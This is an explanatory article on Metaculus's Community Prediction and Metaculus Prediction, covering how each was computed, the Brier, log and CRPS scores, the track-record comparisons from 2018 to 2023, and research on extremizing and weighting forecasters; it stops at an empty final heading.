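# The Metaculus Prediction and the Community Prediction

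## How the two aggregates worked

Metaculus is a website where people give probabilities for future events and software combines their forecasts into one number for each question. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched it in 2015. In the blog post *Metaculus*, Laughlin later counted roughly half a million forecasts from more than 10,000 people on nearly 7,000 questions. From June 2017 to November 2024, the site computed two combined forecasts, or aggregates, from the same individual forecasts. The Community Prediction (CP) is a median of each forecaster's latest forecast, with more weight on recent ones. The Metaculus Prediction (MP) came from a statistical model that also accounted for each forecaster's past performance.

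Most questions are either binary or continuous. A binary question resolves Yes or No, and forecasters answer with a probability. In its FAQ, Metaculus gives the example of whether the US unemployment rate would stay above 5% through November 2021, which resolved No. A continuous question asks for a number or a date, and forecasters answer with a probability distribution, which they shape with sliders over the question's range. One question asked for the four-week average of initial US jobless claims in July 2021 and resolved at 395,000. Administrators resolve every question. If the facts stay unclear, or an assumption behind the question fails, they resolve the question as ambiguous or annul it, and it isn't scored.

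Metaculus asks people for their probabilities and combines them into a forecast. In a prediction market, the forecast is instead the price at which traders buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. A market has only that one price, while an aggregator like Metaculus has every individual forecast and can combine them in any way its operators choose. In a reply printed in Slate Star Codex's *Why Not More Excitement About Prediction Aggregation?* (2017), Aguirre wrote that with enough people, questions and data, a site can correct its probabilities based on past accuracy and identify the really good forecasters. Aguirre added in the comments under the post that an aggregator can keep its number hidden, whereas a market always shows a current price. The MP used all of these options.

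### Scores and evaluation times

The two aggregates can be compared by their Brier scores. A forecast's Brier score is (p − o)², the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. Someone who picks probabilities at random averages 0.33, as Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus point out in a post on the site's AI forecasts.

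Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. If a forecaster gives each of a set of events a 30% chance and 30% of them happen, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. But the forecaster's average score is 0.21, close to the 0.25 that comes from always forecasting 50%. An aggregate's Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with another forecast's score on the same questions.

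The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. For a forecast of 80%, it is −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not. Higher is better, and the maximum on binary questions is 0. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalises confident mistakes. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9%. If the event happens, the log score rises by about 0.009. If it does not, the log score falls by 2.3, while the Brier score worsens by less than 0.02. An aggregate that pushes probabilities towards the extremes can therefore look reckless under the log score even if it looks harmless under the Brier score. Metaculus recorded in its log of site updates that it had changed the definition of the log score, so older and newer published figures may not share a scale.

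Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the score is the probability placed on the right answer, and the question is whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecast of about 17% scores 0.72 on average, but a forecast of 5% scores 0.80.

For continuous questions there is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which extends the Brier score to forecasts of a number or date. Rescale the question's range so that it runs from 0 to 1, and let F(x) be the probability that the forecaster gives to an answer of x or less. Then

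CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{outcome ≤ x})² dx,

where the term 1{outcome ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. The formula in effect splits the question into a continuum of binary ones ("will the answer be x or less?") and averages their Brier scores. Lower is again better. On a question with a range from 0 to 100 and a true answer of 50, a completely flat forecast scores 0.083, and a forecaster who stakes everything on exactly 40 scores 0.10.

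The log score also has a continuous version, which takes the logarithm of the forecaster's probability density at the true answer. It ignores the rest of the distribution, so it gives no credit for probability placed near the true answer. The CRPS does, and on the rescaled range it never exceeds 1. The continuous log score has no lower limit of its own, so Metaculus creates one by adding a thin uniform layer to every distribution.

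Forecasts change while a question is open, so a score also depends on when it is taken. Metaculus's track-record page has offered three evaluation times: when the question resolves, when it closes to new forecasts, and "all times", an average over the whole period it was open. If an aggregate stands at 50% for one day and 80% for the next two, and the question then closes and the event happens, the Brier score at close is 0.04. The all-times score is 0.11, because the first day's score of 0.25 gets a third of the weight. Forecasters know more near the end, so scores at close or resolution usually make an aggregate look better. The all-times score is closer to what a reader would have got by checking the forecast on a random day.

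### The Community Prediction

The CP requires only the forecasts and the order in which they arrived. For a binary question the procedure runs as follows.

1. Keep only the latest forecast from each forecaster.
2. Number these forecasts from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest.
3. Give forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n.
4. Sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and add up their weights in that order. The CP is the forecast at which the running total reaches half of all the weight.

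Here is the calculation for five forecasters whose latest forecasts, from oldest to newest, are 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80%.

| n | Forecast | e^√n | Share of weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.72 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 30% | 4.11 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 40% | 5.65 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 60% | 7.39 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 80% | 9.36 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

The running total passes one half at the fourth forecast, so the CP is 60%. The plain median would be 40%. If the same five forecasts had arrived in the opposite order, with 20% as the newest, the CP would be 30%. The weights let the CP follow the drift in opinion, which is upwards in the first case and downwards in the second. Like any median, the CP is also little affected by outliers. If the last forecaster had answered 99% instead of 80%, it would still be 60%.

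In large crowds, the weighting favors new forecasts less steeply than its exponential form might suggest. On a question with 100 forecasters, the newest forecast carries about 5% of the weight, against 1% under an equal split, and the newest dozen or so together carry half. The number of new forecasts needed to shift the CP grows roughly with the square root of the number of forecasters. Metaculus says the CP is intended to be a consensus that responds to big changes in opinion without being very sensitive to outliers.

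The weights depend on the order in which forecasts arrive, not their dates. If nobody submits or updates a forecast on a question for a year, its CP stays the same, however much has happened in the meantime. Metaculus addressed this weakness in later changes to the CP.

For continuous questions Metaculus applied the same weights to the forecasters' distributions and blended them into a single community distribution.

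Forecasters could usually see the CP while forecasting, so they made many of the forecasts that went into both aggregates knowing what the crowd thought. Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, complained in 2017 that he had to cover much of the screen with his hand to form an opinion before seeing everyone else's. Aguirre replied that Metaculus had considered hiding the CP until enough forecasts were in, so that the first person to answer would not sway the rest. Metaculus later did this. According to its update log, the CP stayed hidden until ten different people had forecast; previously, one user could reveal it by making ten forecasts. Many tournaments hide it for longer at the start, since a forecaster could otherwise earn decent scores by copying it.

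### The Metaculus Prediction

Metaculus introduced the MP in June 2017. Aguirre gave the fullest early description of it a few weeks later, in the Future of Life Institute podcast *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (2017). He said that the median was already better than almost every individual forecaster, and that Metaculus had tried two ways of improving on it and found that both helped.

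The first was performance weighting, which gives more influence to forecasters with better past scores. It makes sense only if good records reflect skill and not luck. Aguirre reported that they did, since people who had done well up to a given date went on to do better than others. A larger crowd also helps, because the best 1% of 10,000 forecasters are 100 people, whereas a small panel may not include anyone that good.

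The other was recalibration, which adjusts stated probabilities to match how often such events have happened. Aguirre explained that when Metaculus users said 95%, the event typically happened about 80% of the time. Once a site has enough resolved questions to measure that gap, it can correct for it by treating 95% as closer to 80%.

Later descriptions from Metaculus are shorter. In its FAQ, Metaculus calls the MP the system's best estimate of how a question will resolve, and attributes it to "a sophisticated model to calibrate and weight each user". Metaculus said it hoped the result would be "better than the best of the community", a more ambitious target than beating the median. Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred of Metaculus add that the MP weighted forecasts by past performance and then extremized the combined probability, moving it away from 50% and towards 0% or 100%, to make up for systematic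 biases in human judgment.

Aguirre and the staff may be describing different adjustments. Reading a 95% forecast as 80% moves it toward 50%, while extremizing moves it away. A model could do both at different stages. If individual forecasters are overconfident but the crowd's median is too cautious, the model could moderate each person's forecasts first and then extremize the combined forecast. Alternatively, Metaculus may have changed its method at some point after 2017. The published descriptions are consistent with either explanation.

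They also leave out most of what anyone would need to reproduce the MP. None of them gives a formula for the weights, the strength of the extremizing, or the score used to measure past performance. Nor do they explain how the model handled newcomers with no record, and a growing site must have had many of them. When a reader asked how the MP was calculated, a staff member posting as christian recommended one founder's primer on the Metaculus scoring rule as the best resource. Anyone who has the individual forecasts can work out the CP with a pocket calculator, but outsiders could judge the MP only by its results.

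While a question was open, most people could see only the CP. Metaculus displayed the MP only after the question had closed. Aguirre explained in the Future of Life Institute podcast that if the better forecast were on display, everybody would adopt it. That would reduce the variety of forecasts and also undermine the model, which worked by identifying forecasters who knew something and giving their predictions more weight. If those forecasters switched to the published MP, the model would give the most weight to copies of its own earlier output and lose the benefit of what they knew. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley and the other guest, wondered whether any aggregation method could still work after being made public. Aguirre agreed that it was an interesting problem, and for the time being Metaculus avoided it by withholding the MP until questions closed.

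Under a later exception to the rule, users who had reached a high enough level on the site could spend "tachyons", its internal currency, to unlock the MP on an open question, as christian explained to the same reader. The question at issue concerned a global catastrophe, and its MP was below its CP, which the reader learned only because a staff member passed it on. For nearly everyone who consulted Metaculus about an open question, including anyone who quoted its forecasts, the "Metaculus forecast" was the CP.

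Metaculus also calculated a "Metaculus postdiction" for resolved questions. This was a version of the MP fitted with data from all the other questions on the site, including ones that resolved later. For a question that closed in 2018, the MP could use only the records that forecasters had built up by then, while the postdiction could also use their performance in 2019 and 2020. It might therefore give a lot of weight to someone who had barely started forecasting in 2018. Because the fitting excluded the question's own outcome, the postdiction is a fair guide to what the model might achieve with plenty of data. But nobody could have had that forecast in 2018, so a good score for the postdiction is no evidence that the MP was any good at the time.

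## What the track record showed, 2018 to 2023

Metaculus published the scores of both aggregates on a track-record page. In February 2018, about eight months after the MP began, it added filters for date and category. The announcement, *Track record improvements*, reported that the MP's Brier score over the previous six months was 33% lower than the CP's. On biology questions it was 75% lower. On cryptocurrency questions both aggregates scored above 0.24, hardly better than answering 50% every time.

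A modest difference between two forecasts can produce a 75% reduction in Brier score. If the CP is at 80%, the MP is at 90% and the event happens, their scores are 0.04 and 0.01, so the MP's is 75% lower. If the event does not happen, the scores are 0.64 and 0.81. The bolder forecast gains 0.03 when it is right and loses 0.17 when it is wrong, so one upset cancels nearly six successes. A short run of questions in which the favourite keeps winning can therefore make an extremizing model look very accurate. Metaculus did not report how many biology questions it had counted, but there cannot have been many. Even in 2021, the track record held only 885 binary questions across all subjects.

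Metaculus also asked its own forecasters, "Is the Metaculus prediction better than all users?" Eighty-three forecasters answered, with a CP of 50%. Metaculus resolved the question No, so the MP fell short of the hope that it would beat the best of the community. But one better user among thousands is enough for a No, even if the MP beat everyone else. Some users will also come out ahead by luck, especially if they answer only a few questions. Someone who puts 99% on three near-certainties has an almost perfect Brier score, and a fair comparison would score the MP on those same three questions. The result therefore doesn't show whether the MP was better than the CP.

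### The claim of a 24% lead

isaduan's *A Framework of Prediction Technologies*, a LessWrong post from a summer research project at the Stanford Existential Risk Institute, reported that the MP outperformed the community median from 2015 to 2021 by 24% on binary questions and 9% on continuous ones. A commenter who checked this against the track-record page gave their own figures for binary questions and could not find any way of dividing the data that produced 24%.

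| Period | Evaluation time | CP Brier | MP Brier | CP log | MP log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | Resolution | 0.121 | 0.116 | 0.420 | 0.431 |
| Whole record | Close | 0.123 | 0.116 | 0.412 | 0.431 |
| Whole record | All times | 0.153 | 0.146 | 0.274 | 0.295 |
| From July 2018 | Resolution | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.462 | 0.448 |
| From July 2018 | Close | 0.105 | 0.113 | 0.463 | 0.426 |
| From July 2018 | All times | 0.147 | 0.156 | 0.260 | 0.226 |

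Over the whole record, the MP was slightly ahead on both scores at every evaluation time, but from July 2018 onwards the CP was ahead in every comparison. The MP's overall lead on binary questions therefore came entirely from the earlier ones.

The commenter preferred the later start date because the MP did not exist until June 2017. MP scores for questions that closed before then can only come from running the model in hindsight. Starting in July 2018 also allows a year for records of forecasters' performance to accumulate, which should have helped the model.

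The MP had a higher log score than the CP on continuous questions at all three evaluation times in both periods, by about 3 to 5%. From July 2018, the MP scored 2.35 against the CP's 2.28 at resolution, 2.38 against 2.27 at close, and 1.79 against 1.73 over all times.

In reply, isaduan explained that the 24% came from the Metaculus postdiction. At resolution, the postdiction had an average log score of 0.519 on the 885 binary questions, compared with 0.419 for the CP, a difference of 24%. On 537 continuous questions, the postdiction scored 2.43 and the CP scored 2.25. That difference is 8%, close to the 9% in the post.

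On binary questions over the whole record, the MP beat the CP by 0.011 in log score, about a ninth of the postdiction's lead. On continuous questions it led by 0.06, a third of the postdiction's 0.18. Most of the improvement that isaduan had credited to the MP depended on learning from questions that resolved later.

Later data lengthens the forecasters' records, but it can also leak information about the answer. Suppose Metaculus asks in January whether bitcoin will pass one price by June, and separately whether it will pass a slightly higher one. If bitcoin passes both prices, both questions resolve Yes. The model's postdiction for one question leaves out that question's outcome but still uses the other's. The model can then give more weight to forecasters who were bullish on the other question, and they were probably bullish on this one too. A model run in January could not have used either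 outcome to weight the forecasters.

The postdiction also used Metaculus's current algorithm, whereas the MP used whatever version was running at the time. Developers tend to keep changes that improve scores on past questions. Some of those changes capture lasting patterns and others only fit noise in the sample, and scores on the same questions cannot distinguish the two.

### Why percentages mislead

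The commenter added that a percentage difference was almost certainly the wrong way to compare Brier scores. The problem is worse for log scores, because their zero point is set by convention. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, but the binary log scores in the table are positive, so Metaculus must have added a constant, most likely to make a 50% forecast score zero.

If the page used base-2 logarithms and added 1, a 50% forecast would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. Removing the 1 would then change the postdiction's score from 0.519 to −0.481 and the CP's from 0.419 to −0.581. The gap would still be 0.100, but it would be 17% of the size of the CP's score instead of 24%, even though the forecasts were the same. Adding a constant larger than 1 would also shrink the percentage.

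On the same assumption about the scale, the postdiction's lead of 0.100 over the CP means that it typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 7% higher, for example 75% where the CP gave 70%. The MP's lead of 0.011 is equivalent to giving 70.5% instead of 70%.

A perfect forecast has a Brier score of zero, but nobody can achieve that on questions that depend partly on chance. At resolution, the MP's Brier score over the whole record was 0.005 lower than the CP's 0.121, a reduction of 4%. The MP removed nearly a quarter of the avoidable error if 0.100 of the CP's score came from chance that no forecaster could have foreseen, but only 4% if all of the CP's error was avoidable. Without an estimate of the unavoidable part, the share of avoidable error that the MP removed is unknown.

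### Scores from 2021 to 2023

The MP was again slightly ahead on questions that resolved in 2021. Its Brier score was 0.107 and the CP's was 0.108, according to Metaculus' *FAQ*. A forecaster who gave 67.3% to the correct answer on every question would match the MP's score, and one who gave 67.1% would match the CP's. Metaculus now shows the MP only in a separate tool called the Aggregation Explorer.

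In April 2023, the track-record page covered 1,735 binary questions. Averaged over all times, the Brier score was 0.122 for the MP and 0.127 for the CP. Those averages include the old questions on which the MP had built its early lead, so on their own they are weak evidence of how well the MP was performing by 2023.

The two snapshots allow a rough estimate of the scores on the newer questions. In the commenter's figures, the all-times scores were 0.146 for the MP and 0.153 for the CP, on about 885 questions. By the later snapshot, the averages had fallen to 0.122 and 0.127 on 1,735 questions, so the roughly 850 questions added in between must have averaged about 0.097 for the MP and 0.100 for the CP. Rounding alone could double the gap of 0.003 or erase it, and the estimate assumes that Metaculus did not revise its older scores. Still, it suggests that the CP's lead from July 2018 to 2021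 did not continue at the same size, and that the two were about level on the newer questions, with the MP perhaps slightly ahead.

### What changes the winner

The start date matters partly because the community changed. By Metaculus's own calibration measure, it was much more underconfident before 2020 than afterwards. A model that had learned to push cautious forecasts towards 0% or 100% would gain at first, but could push them too far once the community became more confident. That would fit the MP's early lead and later deficit, though the hindsight scores for questions that closed before June 2017 may also have contributed.

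The evaluation time also had a large effect. In spring 2023, the track-record page listed these Brier scores for all binary questions at different times before resolution.

| Time before resolution | Questions | CP | MP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.092 | 0.087 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 0.106 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 0.109 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 |
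| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | 0.182 |

The MP's lead was 0.005 at resolution and 0.034 a year earlier, but the rows cover different questions, since only a question that stayed open for more than a year can have a score from a year before resolution. Older questions are likely to be overrepresented among these, and the MP did best on older questions. The larger lead could therefore reflect the mix of questions, or it could mean the model was most useful when there was little news and forecasters had to rely on judgement. The last row has only eight questions, too few to support any conclusion.

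The figures from July 2018 to 2021 show the opposite pattern. The MP trailed by 0.001 at resolution and by 0.009 over all times, so including earlier forecasts made it look worse. The two sets of figures don't show that the MP was generally better at long range, but they do show that a score at resolution, which the page displayed by default, can leave out most of the difference between the aggregates.

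The result also depended on question type, with the MP leading on continuous questions but trailing on binary ones over the same period. One possible reason is the way the CP combines continuous forecasts. If half the forecasters expect a value near 40 and the other half a value near 60, blending their distributions produces a wide forecast with two humps. Such blends are often less confident than they should be, so a model can improve them by narrowing the distribution. A median of binary forecasts has no comparable spread to narrow. Subject matter also affected the result, especially for questions about AI.

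The track-record page let visitors choose between two scores, three evaluation times, two main question types, and any dates and categories, so they could find a comparison that favoured either aggregate. In a fair test, an analyst would fix these choices before looking at the results and compare the aggregates question by question.

A paired test subtracts the MP's Brier score from the CP's on each question, then checks whether the average difference is large compared with its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. Pairing helps because the same questions are hard for both aggregates, so when a surprise worsens both scores, most of the effect cancels out in the difference.

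Metaculus did not publish the standard deviation of these differences, which affects whether the MP's lead of 0.005 in April 2023 could be luck. Suppose each aggregate's Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, which is plausible. If the averages came from two separate sets of 1,735 questions, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 0.007, and the lead could easily be luck. If the aggregates answered the same questions and their scores had a correlation of 0.95, the standard error would be 0.0015, and the lead would be more than three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. With a correlation of 0.8, the lead would be only 1.6 standard errors, and the result would be in doubt.

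The smaller gaps are less certain. Even if all 885 questions in the 2021 record had come from July 2018 or later, the standard error at a correlation of 0.95 would be about 0.002. The CP's lead of 0.001 at resolution would then be well within the noise, but its lead of 0.009 over all times would not.

These calculations treat every question as independent, which understates the uncertainty. Metaculus often asks several questions about the same election, epidemic or market, and one surprise can decide them all. If questions came in groups of five, and the difference between the aggregates was always the same within each group, 1,735 questions would provide only as much information as 347 independent ones. The standard error would more than double, from 0.0015 to 0.0034, and the MP's lead of 0.005 would no longer be convincing. A careful test would therefore group related questions before estimating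 the error.

It would also need both forecasts for exactly the same questions at the same moments. The track-record page did not quite provide this. In April 2023, its averages for forecasts a tenth of the way through each question's life were 0.152 for the MP on 1,672 questions and 0.160 for the CP on 1,667. The five extra questions could have moved the MP's average by at most 0.003, so they cannot explain the whole gap, but they would matter if the averages were as close as they were in 2021. Metaculus does use the paired approach to score individuals. Its Peer score compares each forecaster's log score with those of the other forecasters on the same question.

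Finally, the test would need the MP's values as the model produced them at the time. Metaculus set up something close to this in January 2022, when it opened a question on how much better the MP would be than the CP on binary questions over the 365 days after the MP's next update. Counting only from the update would exclude the questions Metaculus had used to build the new version. The question attracted 17 forecasters, whose latest estimate was 1.04 (Metaculus, 2022). If that number is a ratio of the two scores, they expected the MP to lead by about 4%. The question closed to new forecasts in January 2024 and is scheduled to resolve in 2030.

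## Whether weighting and extremizing improve a crowd forecast

The MP combined performance weighting with extremizing, and its published scores show only their joint effect. Research on other crowds and several tests on Metaculus data give some idea of how much each can improve a forecast.

### The case for extremizing

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where every possible chance of heads is equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip, and both see heads. Each expert should put the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3, but someone who knew about both flips would say 3/4. The average and the median of the two forecasts are both 2/3, so an aggregator can only reach 3/4 by making a more extreme forecast than either expert's.

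According to *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, an aggregate that always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts is never efficient in practice if the forecasters use their information accurately. The CP is a median, so it can never go beyond the most confident forecast in the crowd.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give two explanations for why averages are too cautious. The first is that random errors near the ends of the scale pull the average towards 50%, because someone who should say 98% can err upwards by only two points but downwards by many more. This doesn't affect a median, so it is no reason to extremize the Community Prediction. The second, which does apply to medians, is that forecasters hedge because they know they are missing some of the evidence. The aggregate keeps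 this hedging even though the crowd as a whole has more evidence than any one member.

The usual way to extremize works on the odds, p/(1 − p). Raise them to a power a and convert back to a probability:

q = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

The forecast moves away from 50% if a is above 1 and towards 50% if a is below 1. For example, if a is 1.5 and the crowd forecast is 80%, the original odds are 4 to 1. Raising 4 to the power 1.5 gives 8, so the new odds are 8 to 1 and the new forecast is 8/9, or 88.9%. The 1.5 is only an illustration, because Metaculus never disclosed the MP's setting.

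Whether this helps depends on how often events happen when the crowd says 80%.

| True chance | Expected Brier score at 80% | Expected Brier score at 88.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.160 | 0.168 |
| 88.9% | 0.107 | 0.099 |

The possible gain and loss are equal, and the break-even point is 84.4%, halfway between the two forecasts. Under the log score, the loss in the first case (0.033) is somewhat larger than the gain in the second (0.028).

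Evidence from geopolitical forecasting favours extremizing. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, derived an aggregator that averages the forecasters' log odds and multiplies the result by a single parameter, *a*. On 69 geopolitical events and the forecasts of more than 1,300 experts, it beat several widely used methods. Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, recalibrated each person's forecasts and then averaged the log odds. This gave a Brier score 26.7% better than simple averaging and did better on 86% of the individual problems. But only one of the two reasons for extremizing a simple average of probabilities also applies to a median, so the CP had less room for improvement.

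### When extremizing makes a forecast worse

In the coin example, the experts saw different flips. If they had seen the same flip, 2/3 would be the right answer and extremizing would add error. The aggregator receives the same two forecasts in both cases, so it can't tell from the forecasts alone whether to extremize.

When forecasters share evidence, the best forecast can even be closer to 50% than their average is. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) uses a model of loan defaults in which every default rate is equally likely at the start. Suppose each of two experts has seen two past loans. One saw two defaults and forecasts 75%, while the other saw one default and forecasts 50%, so the average is 62.5%. If they saw four different loans, three defaulted, and the best forecast is 66.7%. If they both saw the same defaulted loan,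 there were only three loans and two defaults, and the best forecast is 60%.

Metaculus forecasters share a lot of evidence. They read the same news and each other's comments, and most of them can see the CP. Lichtendahl and colleagues note that their result agrees with an earlier finding that extremizing does little for teams already good at sharing information, such as teams of superforecasters, the top performers in a US government forecasting tournament.

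They also question the choice of 50% as the starting point. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, so a forecast of 30% already reflects evidence for rain. Extremizing away from 50% with a = 1.5 lowers the forecast to 22%. Extremizing the log odds away from the 10% base rate by the same factor raises it to 46%. Extremizing from the base rate fits the argument about scattered evidence better, because the forecasters' evidence moved them from the base rate rather than from 50%.

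Lichtendahl and colleagues combined the forecasts of three statistical models in two tests on real data, one covering about a million home loans and the other 73,000 used cars. Their best method extremized the average about 80% of the time and did the opposite the rest of the time. It improved on the plain average by only about 1% in log score, although these machine-learning models, trained on the same data, probably have more in common than human forecasters do. The theoretical paper *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) similarly finds that when forecasters have different amounts of information, an average of their transformed probabilities is more likely than not to need extremizing, but extremizing isn't guaranteed to improve it.

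The best values of a for the geopolitical data ranged from 1.161 to 3.921. The lowest value turns a forecast of 80% into 83%, and the highest turns it into 99.6%. Picking the value that would have worked best on past questions risks fitting a to chance results.

Neyman and Roughgarden looked for an extremizing factor that didn't depend on past outcomes. They asked which factor gives the best guarantee under the worst possible spread of evidence among the experts, provided that each additional expert's evidence tends to add less than the last. The best factor rises with the number of experts, from about 1.29 for two toward √3, or 1.73, in large crowds. With five experts, extremizing guarantees at least 41% of the improvement over the base rate that someone with all the evidence could achieve, compared with 34% for the plain average and 20% for an expert picked at random.

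This guarantee is for the worst case, so the factor may not be the best one for a particular crowd. Neyman and Roughgarden also prove that no fixed factor does well both when the experts' evidence is identical and when it is independent. Their theorem is about estimates of a quantity, such as GDP growth, so using the factor on log odds is an extrapolation.

### Tests on Metaculus questions

Jaime Sevilla made that extrapolation, tested it on 899 resolved binary questions from Metaculus, and reported the scores below in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021). The log loss is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better in both columns. "Recent" means the method used the CP's recency weights.

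| Method | Brier | Log loss | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log odds, recent, extremized from 36% by up to 1.73 | 0.106 | 0.340 | 899 |
| Mean log odds, recent, extremized from 50% by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 | 899 |
| Mean log odds, recent, extremized from 50% by up to 1.73 | 0.111 | 0.351 | 899 |
| MP | 0.111 | 0.361 | 774 |
| Mean log odds, recent | 0.116 | 0.370 | 899 |
| Median, recent (the CP's method) | 0.121 | 0.381 | 899 |
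| Mean probability, recent | 0.122 | 0.392 | 899 |
| Median, all forecasts equal | 0.134 | 0.418 | 899 |
| Always 36% | 0.230 | 0.652 | 899 |

Favouring newer forecasts gave the largest gain, improving the median by 0.013. Replacing the median with mean log odds gained 0.005, and extremizing gained another 0.005.

The top row relies partly on hindsight, because its base rate of 36% is the share of these same questions that resolved Yes. Sevilla considered the rate fairly stable over time but was more hesitant to recommend this version. The factor of 1.55 also came from these questions. The third row is a fairer test because its factor came from the theorem and its starting point was 50%. It matched the MP's Brier score without using anyone's track record.

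That comparison has a weakness, because 125 of the questions had no MP score. Metaculus's track record from 2021 gave the MP a Brier score of 0.116 at resolution on 885 questions. If the two figures are compatible, the missing questions were harder than average, with scores around 0.15, and the simple formula may have done slightly better than the MP.

In an earlier round of tests, the result depended on the extremizing factor. A commenter on another of Sevilla's posts compared pooling methods on 847 Metaculus questions and found that extremizing with a factor of 2.5 worsened the log loss from 0.370 to 0.386. Sevilla tried 1.5 instead, and the extremized forecast scored best. The commenter objected that some factor will always improve past forecasts unless they were perfectly calibrated, so the improvement is weak evidence that extremizing will help future ones.

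The commenter then chose the extremizing factor that had worked best on the previous 100 questions and applied it to the next ones, which anyone could have done at the time. Over the latest 200 or so questions, the extremized forecast did marginally better than both the median and the plain mean of log odds, but they found the three practically indistinguishable.

### Weighting forecasters by track record

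Like Aguirre at Metaculus, the Good Judgment Project found that good forecasters tend to stay good. This research team recruited thousands of volunteers for the US government's tournament. Each year it named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and let them work together the following year. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) report in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that the superforecasters were then substantially more accurate than every other group. Part of that advantage may have come from working in elite teams, which Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues list as one of five reasons for the project's success, alongside talent-spotting, training, ordinary teamwork and new aggregation algorithms.

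Even if some forecasters are consistently better than others, weighting may help little in a large crowd. Suppose 100 forecasters make independent errors. Ten are experts with a typical error of 10 percentage points, and the other 90 have a typical error of 20. A plain average of their forecasts has a typical error of 1.9 points. Averaging only the experts gives an error of 3.2, because ten forecasts cancel out less noise than 100. The best possible weights count each expert four times as much as each non-expert and bring the error down to 1.75, which is less than a tenth below that of the plain average.

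Real errors aren't independent, and weighting can't remove a mistake that the whole crowd makes. But it can improve the forecast much more than in this example if the experts know something that the others don't. Satopää and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, so it doesn't use information that only a few people have.

In practice, nobody knows exactly which forecasters are better. Suppose one forecaster's true average Brier score is 0.02 better than another's, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. They would have to answer about 225 of the same questions before the gap reached two standard errors. Most volunteers answer far fewer, so their weights partly reflect luck. In a related result that forecasting researchers call the forecast combination puzzle, a simple average often beats a weighted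 one because the weights are hard to estimate.

### The best forecasters against the crowd

A Metaculus employee tested whether a few people with excellent records could beat the crowd. For each binary question, the employee ranked forecasters by their reputation score before the question opened. This score, which the MP used internally, averages how many points people earned relative to others on past questions, and newcomers start at −0.5. The employee then used the CP's recency-weighted median to combine the forecasts of the best 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 people, did the same for everyone else, and compared both groups' Brier scores with those of the full CP and the MP.

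The best forecasters never clearly beat the full CP, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters they did worse on average. Groups of five top forecasters also did worse than everyone else combined. Groups of 20 or more reliably beat everyone else on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but no group did on questions with 200 or more. Removing the top forecasters made the CP worse. Surprisingly, removing the 5 to 30 people with the lowest reputations also made it slightly worse. Many of them may have been newcomers rather than bad forecasters.

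The Metaculus Prediction was the most accurate method in most of the comparisons, though its lead over the Community Prediction may have been smaller on questions with more forecasters. The employee suspected that it did well because it gave good forecasters more weight without discarding the others, extremized, and pooled forecasts with a more sophisticated method than a median.

The sample contained 1,033 questions with at least 50 forecasters, but only 175 with at least 200 and 27 with at least 600. The employee gave no margins of error, so the results for the largest crowds could easily be noise. The small groups were also at a disadvantage because scores covered the whole time a question was open, and a few experts together update less often than hundreds of people do. The employee agreed with a commenter that stale forecasts probably explained a sizable part of the result. The study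 is therefore better evidence against replacing a crowd with a few experts than against giving those experts more weight within it.

A study of the 2023–24 flu season compared performance weighting with equal weighting. Thomas McAndrew's laboratory at Lehigh University worked with Metaculus to collect weekly human forecasts for ten US states from October 2023 to March 2024. Forecasters predicted the peak number of flu hospitalizations and the week when it would occur. According to the abstract, printed in *christian's Quick takes* (2023), a running thread of Metaculus news, the performance-weighted combination tended to be more accurate on both questions and, unlike the equally weighted one, became more certain around the peak.

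Both combinations underestimated the size of the peak early in the season, and the weighted forecast placed the peak too late until it had passed. The researchers suggest that weighting helped by favouring experienced forecasters. The abstract doesn't give the size of the improvement, and results from ten states in a single flu season are far from independent. Still, the result fits the MP's stronger record on continuous questions.

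### Why the MP gained so little

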